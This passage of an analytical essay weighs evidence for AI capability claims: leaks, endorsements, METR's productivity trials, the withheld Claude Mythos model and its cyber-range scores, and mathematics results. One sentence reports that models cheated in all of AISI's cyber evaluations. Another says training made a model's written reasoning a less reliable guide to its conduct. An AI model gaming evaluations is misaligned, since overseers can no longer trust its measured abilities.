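People mostly remember the leaks that came true. Suppose 100 leaks circulate in a year, 20 authentic and 80 invented, and ten of the invented ones turn out to be nearly right by luck. After the launches, people quote the 30 that were right, and the people who posted the other 70 delete them or stop mentioning them. Leaks then look reliable in hindsight, although each had only a 20% chance of being authentic when it appeared.

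These numbers are made up, and no one seems to have done the real count, which would mean listing every leak before the launches and scoring them all afterwards. But misses are easy to find. Before V4's release, rumours put its price at $0.27 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), but CAISI lists $1.74 for the Pro version's input. BestHub expected the model in mid-February, but Kilo Code was still waiting for it at the end of the month. Kilo Code also recalls the excitement about Claude Sonnet 5, "which turned out to be Sonnet 4.6".

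The Grok, Gemini and Mythos leaks come from a sample that favors leaks that held up, so their record is little help in judging the next screenshot. A leak's origin is more useful evidence. The Gemini card was on Google's server, and there is an archived copy. Two outside security researchers had found and examined the Mythos files before Fortune published. The DeepSeek screenshot had no origin that anyone could inspect. An evaluator can usually check the origin on the day of the leak, without waiting to see whether the numbers prove correct.

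### What endorsers saw and what they received

An endorsement should count for more if the endorser ran a test than if they watched a demonstration, and for less if the company both supplied the evidence and rewarded the endorser.

| Endorser | What the endorser did | What the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, on Grok 4 and Claude Fable 5 | Ran its own benchmarks | Access before release |
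| Developers surveyed by DeepSeek | Judged V4-Pro as a tool for their work | Apparently, their jobs |
| Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Use Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws | Access that others can't get, and for some, credits |
| Guests at Anthropic's retreat for chief executives | Try or watch unreleased models, on Anthropic's terms | Two days at a country house |
| Online creators with sponsorship deals | Promote the product | Sometimes hundreds of thousands of dollars |

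Artificial Analysis gives the most useful kind of endorsement. xAI let it test Grok 4 early, and it ranked the model first on its index with 73 points, three ahead of models from OpenAI and Google. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) disclosed the same arrangement with Anthropic and ranked that model first on a test of office work. Early access is a favour, since a benchmarking company gains readers by publishing on launch day and might lose that access after an unfavourable result. But Artificial Analysis applies the same tests to every company's models, and others can test a public model themselves within hours. Mathematicians who check an AI's proof are in an even better position because they can examine the whole result.

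DeepSeek surveyed 85 developers and researchers, apparently its own staff. ForkLog reports that 52% were ready to make V4-Pro their main coding model and another 39% leaned that way. Unlike most endorsers, these people had used the model on real work, but they also knew DeepSeek was asking, which may have made their answers more favorable.

Endorsers can receive rewards other than cash. According to the website Hackermouse, Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits under Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. This is a sensible way to get a defensive tool to volunteers who couldn't afford it, but it makes their praise weaker evidence than praise from customers who pay full price. Files in the Mythos leak describe a retreat Anthropic had planned at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside,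 where European chief executives would "experience unreleased Claude capabilities". A guest could be sincerely impressed without having tried the model on any of their own tasks.

Sponsored posts are the clearest case of endorsements that add little, because they are evidence of a company's marketing budget rather than of what its AI can do. Aftermath's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* cites a CNBC report that Google and Microsoft have paid creators $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. Entrepreneur's *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* adds that some also get early access, travel and invitations to events. A sponsored post can still be worth watching if it includes an uncut test on a task of the creator's own.

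A company can also mislead with endorsers who are honest and unpaid. If it gives 50 customers early access and only ten like the model, it still has more than enough praise for a launch post. Each quotation is sincere, but the reader never hears from the other 40 customers. To correct for this, an evaluator needs to know how many customers had access, or find customers the company didn't pick.

### Sincere users can be wrong

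Even endorsements from honest people chosen at random would be unreliable, because people are poor judges of how much an AI tool helps them. The best evidence for this comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, each taking about two hours, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

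The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they had never seen the comparison they were asked about. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. Perhaps the work felt faster because it was easier, and some of them reported that it took less effort.

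The 2025 slowdown no longer applies to current tools. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind today's agents. Becker and colleagues also cautioned at the time that AI might well speed up work on smaller or less familiar projects.

In February 2026, METR reported on a second experiment, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. AI probably saved time, though both intervals include no change.

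The true saving was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people less willing to work without AI, and some participants couldn't say how long a task took because they did other work while an agent ran. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

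Readers have misreported this result in both directions. METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which looks like a slowdown if one takes the minus sign literally. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an academic review, states that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged", apparently because its authors mistook the 18% for a slowdown similar to the earlier 19%. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrected people who claimed that METR had proved an 18% boost. TFD's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample and 25% for the programmer whom AI helped most, but it uses the same data and can't recover the missing tasks.

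In May, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question, and three times as fast. The gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a polished dashboard that the project didn't much need.

METR had some reasons to think the answers were too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected, and METR leans only weakly towards the first explanation. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3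 times for March 2025, in the middle of the period when the trial measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are what one would expect if users still overrate the help they get.

The survey has selection effects, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Even so, METR thinks average gains this large are plausible. An evaluator who hears "AI has doubled what I get done" from a working programmer today should believe that the tool helps, but be less sure that it doubled their output.

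A user may also be right about their own work but miss the problems it causes for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the company Faros AI collected from the tools of 22,000 developers. Individuals' gains persisted into 2026, but code review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains. Testimony from an AI company's own staff has all of these weaknesses and often comes from few people. METR notes that the staff surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and that the one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people.

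### Ten endorsers and one briefing

Listeners usually feel much surer of a claim after hearing it from ten people than after hearing it from one. Whether that added confidence is justified depends on how the ten people learned of it.

Suppose a listener thinks a new model is equally likely to be a big advance or a small one, and that an honest expert who tests it is twice as likely to praise it if the advance is big. After one expert's praise, the odds of a big advance are two to one, a probability of 67%. If ten experts test the model separately and all praise it, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to one. But if all ten are repeating what they heard at the same company briefing, the other nine add almost nothing to the first, and the listener should stay near 67%.

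Most endorsers are partly independent of one another. If *n* people give numerical estimates with errors of similar size, and a share *r* of the variance in those errors is common to all of them, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. Ten endorsers who share nine tenths of their error variance count as 1.1 independent people. If they share half, they count as 1.8, and a hundred such people would still count as slightly less than two. If the 349 workers in METR's survey shared only a tenth of their error variance, for instance because AI makes work feel faster to everyone, they would count as about ten.

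The 2025 trial shows that a whole group of experts can make the same large error. Before the results came out, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict them, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Both groups were wrong by more than 55 points, in the same direction as the programmers. They had presumably read the same earlier studies, which had found large gains on simpler tasks, so their close agreement was weak confirmation.

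Rumours multiply in a similar way. In August 2026, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* described how they usually spread. An account called "leo", with 34,000 followers, posts a hint about an unreleased model. "Chubby", with more than 130,000, repeats it. A writer, investor or chief executive then speculates from Chubby's post, and by the evening a reader has seen the rumour from a dozen people. In one case, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a second Mythos and was using it to train a third. AI news accounts soon repeated this with siren emojis, but the only evidence was still Patel's theory.

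The remedy is to trace each claim back to the people with first-hand knowledge of it and count them. The count can differ between claims in the same story. The two researchers who examined the Mythos files had found them separately, and Anthropic confirmed that the draft existed, which made three witnesses to its existence. But neither researcher had used the model, and every article published that week relied solely on Anthropic, the company selling it, for the claim that the model was far ahead of its rivals.

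## Does withholding a model show that it is powerful?

A company can also support a capability claim by withholding the model. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, and said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version for researchers to use. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had also withheld the training code and the full dataset, and criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

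Others accused OpenAI of chasing publicity. A former OpenAI intern discusses that accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) but takes the research seriously. In late 2016, the writer had searched the output of similar systems for a single plausible sentence, and was later "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *How to Share Dangerous AI* covers the report released with the second-largest version, by which time OpenAI had found no malicious uses and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. In November, nine months after the announcement, OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because few people could have misused the full model before its release. But the second-largest version had been available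 for months, and survey respondents rated its text almost as credible (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91 for the full model).

OpenAI was right that GPT-2 was a large advance, but the harm it feared had not appeared by the time of the full release. A model can be far better than its predecessors without being dangerous, so an evaluator has to check the two claims separately.

### Danger as advertising

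In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating Zuckerberg's sales pitch. Vice applied the term to predictions that AI will kill everyone, and said the people making them are "selling something".

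A commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the usual reply that companies don't normally market a business product by calling it extremely dangerous, or publish long documents about errors that outsiders would have struggled to find. The commenter cited an admission that training had accidentally acted on a model's written reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

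An admission deserves more trust when it makes the product sound worse. The reply therefore works well for that example, since nobody buys a model because its reasoning is harder to trust. It works less well for hacking, because a model that is too good at breaking software must also be good at understanding it, which customers want.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, soon after its draft post leaked. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) stated that the model could find and exploit zero-days in "every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user told it to. A zero-day is a previously undiscovered flaw, and an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw.

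From that sentence, readers can conclude only that the model has succeeded at least once on each kind of system, not how often it succeeds or whether it can break into any particular computer. Carlini and colleagues are fairly open about the conditions. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. They also report failures, including one in which Mythos found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart but could not turn it into a working exploit.

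Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times in their repeat of the experiment.

Outsiders could not check the larger claim that Mythos had found thousands more serious flaws, because over 99% of them were still unfixed and describing them would have helped attackers. As partial evidence, Anthropic reported that its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues used this to project over a thousand critical flaws. That projection is reliable only if the 198 reports were typical, but Anthropic's practice was to send the most severe reports for human review.

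Anthropic also published hashes of some unreleased findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once the document is public, anyone can confirm that it matches. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A hash stops a company from inventing its evidence later, and a missing document would be easy to notice, but a hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious.

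Only Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing and some open-source developers could use the model. The stated purpose was to let them start fixing their systems before similar models spread. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later said in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building complete attacks was a primary reason for the restriction. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's 244-page model card was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

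### Sceptics and defenders

Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, guessed that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say", though he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". He also passed on a friend's argument that outsiders can't tell real concern from fear-mongering used as marketing. That may be true of Anthropic's motives, but an evaluator can find out what a model does without knowing why the company held it back.

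Rob Wiblin, who hosts *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, told his audience that Opus 4.6 could exploit Firefox flaws 1% of the time and Mythos 72% of the time. *Against Credulous AI Hype* objected that Anthropic had used a mock-up of Firefox without some critical defences, and that nearly all of Mythos's successes relied on two flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

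So the 72% is a poor measure of the danger to Firefox users. It is still evidence of a large improvement, because Opus 4.6 managed only about 1% with the two easy flaws available, and Mythos did better than that without them.

The post also cites AISLE, a start-up which reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. A commenter replied that AISLE's business depends on the harness mattering more than the model, and that it had shown its models the relevant code instead of making them search for it. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Another commenter defended AISLE by saying that its own system had been finding real flaws in well-checked software for about six months. That record is better evidence than the recognition test for the claim that earlier models, in a good harness,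 could already do much of this work.

Security professionals tended to be calmer than politicians. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) carries a Reuters analysis from May, when officials in several countries were meeting banks about Mythos and the White House was considering new rules. Isaac Evans, who runs Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about the model's effects in practice. Semgrep sells security software, so it has some reason to play down a rival way of finding flaws.

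An experienced researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. The researcher also said that Mythos found more bugs than earlier models did, even when given a weaker prompt. That matters for security even if an expert could have got the same results from an older model, because it lets less skilled people do the work.

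In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin answered that there was a 50% chance they had been. He also withdrew a line from his April video that called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". The exaggeration was his rather than Anthropic's. Only the best state hackers have shown that they can break into an iPhone remotely, and Anthropic had not shown that Mythos could combine enough flaws to take over a fully updated Windows, Mac or Linux machine.

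But Wiblin argued that it hardly matters for policy whether Mythos was a leap over its rivals. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as capable, dangerous abilities were spreading faster, and there was more reason for a strong response. This is a good argument for a government deciding how urgently to protect its networks. Whether Mythos was a leap still matters for judging Anthropic's reliability, because Anthropic had claimed that it was.

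### Two checkpoints and a test that was too easy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

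The range was easier to attack than a real company's network. AISI gave the model access at the start, nobody was defending the range, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the test may have understated the model's ability, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at the cap.

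AISI then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results, except for GPT-5.5's score on the second range, Cooling Tower, which comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

| Range | Mythos, early checkpoint | Mythos, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
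| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Much of the argument over Mythos came from mixing up the first two columns. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported a tie, which fairly described AISI's results for the early checkpoint. But Anthropic had given its Glasswing partners the stronger checkpoint, so there were correct figures to support both the claim that GPT-5.5 had caught up and the claim that Mythos was well ahead.

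The tests were also becoming too easy. AISI's set of shorter tasks included only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. When two models score near the maximum, the test can't show how far apart they are.

Ten attempts per range is also a small number. If two models were equally good at The Last Ones, their results would still be at least as far apart as six and three about a quarter of the time. The ranges alone therefore don't show that the newer Mythos was better than GPT-5.5, or even than the early checkpoint, though its results on Cooling Tower also suggest that it was.

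Epoch AI had more evidence. In June it combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a special version of its capabilities index. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits, and some were new enough that no model was near the maximum score. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At the usual pace of progress, models would have reached that level around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

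This is good evidence that Anthropic was right about a leap in the ability to build exploits. The size of the lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because the two intervals overlap. Anthropic designed one of the four tests that contributed most to the jump, but it had no role in another of them, AISI's ranges.

### More flaws, or more money spent looking?

Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding flaws, but the evidence for that is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded publicly. The count was about 2.4 times its 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May.

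But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. At the price Anthropic reported for its OpenBSD work, $100 million would pay for 5,000 searches of that size. Spending on that scale might have produced a surge with an older model too. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending, evaluators would have to give an older model the same budget and code.

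Carlini and colleagues describe an internal Anthropic test that ran each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, while Mythos produced 595, a little over twice as many. Mythos also reached the most severe grade, full control of the program, ten times, and the older models never did. By this measure, Mythos was far better at turning a flaw into something dangerous. Anthropic tested its own models, and the same number of runs may not have cost the same for each, but the results agree with Epoch AI's conclusion that the clearest advance was in building exploits.

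Partners' reports add some detail. Epoch AI collected several, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* includes others.

| Who reported | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | As good as elite security researchers, but no new kinds of flaw | Anthropic's own team had been helping |
| Palo Alto Networks | 75 bugs, against a usual 5 to 10 a month, with about 30% false positives | Used OpenAI's models as well, and sells security products |
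| XBOW | "Extremely powerful" for auditing source code, but weaker at validating exploits | Sells AI security testing |
| Amazon's cloud division | Better than earlier models, even on well-tested code | Amazon is an investor in Anthropic |
| curl | One low-severity flaw and four false positives | Other AI tools had already searched the code |

The rise in Mozilla's monthly security fixes seems to have had several causes. According to Wiblin, Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in Firefox during 2025, about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it was using Opus 4.6 in a purpose-built harness, and 423 in April with Mythos. Wiblin estimated that the harness and the new model both made a large difference. The number of fixes also depends on how many hours people and models spent looking, so the jump from 65 to 423 doesn't measure the model's improvement alone.

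The least favourable report came from Stenberg (2026), who leads the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg stressed that "vulnerability" in the title was "singular", and called the April announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools had.

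OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* gives the other reading, that curl is unusually secure, and adds that previous AI tools had found more flaws in it than Mythos did. That would be expected whichever tool was better, because the earlier ones searched first and people had fixed the flaws they found. The result shows that Mythos didn't find many serious flaws that earlier searches had missed, but not whether it overlooked some or there was almost nothing left to find.

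Four of the five reports were false positives, compared with Palo Alto Networks' 30%, but the share of wrong reports depends partly on how many real flaws a program has. If a tool makes four mistakes on every program it examines, 80% of its reports will be wrong for a program with one real flaw and only 10% for a program with 36. Epoch AI notes that curl's maintainers remarked on how few false positives there were.

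Nearly all the partners agreed that the model needed skilled people to work with it. Axios quotes Cisco's guidance that frontier models are wrong about flaws so often that "unreviewed output" is worthless. Mozilla's praise is compatible with this, because a security team that checks every report can benefit greatly from a tool that is often wrong.

### What the restriction cost Anthropic

None of this evidence comes from the decision to withhold the model. That decision adds evidence only if it was a costly signal, meaning that withholding the model would have hurt Anthropic more if its claim were false.

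Withholding Mythos certainly cost Anthropic revenue. The company's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion about three months later, and Wiblin guessed that releasing Mythos would raise it to hundreds of billions. *Against Credulous AI Hype* dismissed that guess as investor marketing, though a commenter pointed out that one more tripling would bring revenue close to $100 billion. If releasing Mythos had tripled revenue immediately, withholding it for the two months before Anthropic sold a similar model would have cost about $10 billion. The real figure was probably much lower, since sales take time to grow and some buyers would only have switched from other Claude models.

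A company gives up more revenue by withholding a better model. Suppose selling a strong model for two months would earn $10 billion, selling a weak one would earn $1 billion, and a reputation for having something too dangerous to sell is worth $2 billion to either company. The company with the weak model would gain $1 billion by withholding it, while the company with the strong model would lose $8 billion. If money were the only motive, refusing to sell would be a sign of a weak model.

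This changes if outsiders get to test the model. If exposure as a bluffer would cost the weak company $3 billion, it loses $2 billion by withholding and would do better to sell. So the point in Anthropic's favour was that it let AISI and dozens of demanding users try the model, some of whom, like Stenberg, were free to say that it had disappointed them. OpenAI risked less by withholding GPT-2, because it had no product on sale in early 2019 and so gave up little revenue.

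The strong company in this example still loses $8 billion, so it must have had another reason to withhold. It might care about the harm. It might also have been unable to serve many customers, so that withholding improved its reputation without losing it any sales. Some evidence supports this second explanation in Anthropic's case. According to the leaked draft, the model would be "very expensive" to use, and according to the Reuters analysis, its computing demands limited who could use it. A chip shortage would explain a small release, but not why Anthropic gave away so much of the access to people who maintain important software when it could have sold it to the highest bidders. However, $100 million in credits is small beside $30 billion in annual revenue, so the gift doesn't rule out a shortage.

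*Against Credulous AI Hype* suggested another motive, that Anthropic was building excitement about a model that wasn't ready before a share sale. But partners were using the model in April, so it was ready. The safeguards for public use may not have been ready, but that also fits Anthropic's explanation. A coming share sale would give any company a reason to make dramatic claims, but less reason to withhold the product, because selling it would bring in revenue, which investors also value.

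Anthropic's next step was a better test of these explanations. On June 9 it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). We would expect a company worried about misuse to do this once it could block the worst requests. A chip shortage might also have eased by June, but it would not have required those safeguards. The release therefore somewhat favours Anthropic's explanation, but it doesn't rule out the others.

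### Stronger models that went on sale

In August 2026, before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the danger threshold in its safety policy. A model is Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. A sceptic could reasonably have compared this warning to the ones OpenAI gave about GPT-2.

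Outside tests soon partly supported the warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the tasks labelled easy and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". On a separate test of complete attacks, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview on that same test, so Sol performed about as well on it as the model Anthropic withheld in April, and Astra scored about twice as high.

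AISI had meanwhile built a harder range, Zero Energy, which, unlike its earlier ranges, had no weak path deliberately left for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

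| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Henry de Zoete, who heads AISI, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". His surprise is informative because AISI had no model to sell and had spent months trying to make the range difficult. Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate below about 78%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April, and Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

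The conditions still favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI tested the model with its safeguards off and no security team watching, and that a setup error gave it a head start. In April AISI had said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring, so how these models perform against alert defenders remains an open question. AISI also found in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to read the records of successful runs and not only count them.

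OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a Critical rating, on sale with safeguards in November. AISI has not yet reported a result for any Anthropic model on Zero Energy, so Astra and Mythos Preview can't be compared directly on that range. Still, Astra finished a harder range in every attempt, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld, finished an easier one in six of ten. Whether a company sells a model depends heavily on how much it trusts its safeguards. An evaluator who assumed that every model on general sale was less capable than Mythos would have badly underestimated Astra.

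## What happened when claims about mathematics were checked?

Months of outside testing did not fully settle how far ahead Claude Mythos was. Claims about mathematics leave much less room for argument, because a proof contains the evidence for its conclusion and anyone with the right training can check it step by step. Between October 2025 and November 2026, AI companies made a series of them, each more ambitious than the last, and other people checked the famous ones.

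### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on erdosproblems.com. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted in October 2025 that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

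Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

A problem can be listed as open long after somebody has solved it, so Sellke's wording was accurate, unlike Weil's. GPT-5's work was still useful, since it found answers that the keeper of the list had missed. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". If GPT-5 supplied references, as Bloom said, this criticism is unfair, because Weil presented the old results as new.

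### The unit distance conjecture

By January 2026, people working with AI had solved Erdős problems that really had been open, according to a timeline from Lean, the project behind a widely used proof-checking language. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a much more famous Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that, as points are added, the number of such pairs can grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. The model constructed arrangements with more of these pairs than the conjecture allows.

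An evaluator had several reasons to be suspicious. The mathematician Michael Harris observed in Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public that same week. According to press coverage quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), the company had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing costs. The announcement also came with comments from nine prominent mathematicians, whom OpenAI had presumably picked.

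None of this affected whether the construction worked, though scepticism about OpenAI's motives was reasonable. The construction was less than five pages long, so any specialist could read all of it, and a mathematician who praised a false proof that short would soon have been embarrassed.

The missing details mattered for judging what the model can do. If OpenAI had tried the model on 500 famous problems and announced its one success, the proof would be just as valid, but the model would be much less impressive than if OpenAI had tried only two. Readers also couldn't tell how much the people who wrote the prompts had contributed.

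### "Don't believe the hype"

On June 2, a working group of 16 mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), a response to AI's growing role in their field. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", they warned policymakers that the technology industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do, and advised them to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

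The advice is better than its heading because it tells officials whom to ask without telling them what to conclude. Alper and colleagues object to companies announcing results in blog posts, often without a paper, before other mathematicians can evaluate them. They say this leads to reports that exaggerate the tool's role and play down the earlier human work it depends on. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* cites Google DeepMind as an example of such secrecy. The company announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but took more than a year to publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

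Their most important argument for an evaluator is that publicity of this kind "misleadingly uses specific mathematical tasks as metrics" for general reasoning. Mathematics attracts AI developers because a computer can check formal proofs, which gives them an almost unlimited supply of feedback for training. Developers then assume that the resulting skill will extend to reasoning in general. But if AI is good at mathematics because of automatic checking, one would expect slower progress in work that nobody can grade automatically, such as negotiating a treaty or running a hospital.

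This argument seems right, but mathematical ability may still extend to other fields. Programming also offers automatic feedback, and so do some kinds of hacking, where an attack either works or fails. A great proof is therefore strong evidence of ability in mathematics, moderate evidence of ability in other work with checkable answers, and weak evidence of ability in anything else.

Mathematicians are an interested source too, because their jobs, funding and credit are at stake. The declaration discusses all three openly. It describes the technology as of May 2026, and an official who remembered only the heading would have been badly prepared for that autumn.

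### What a computer-checked proof settles

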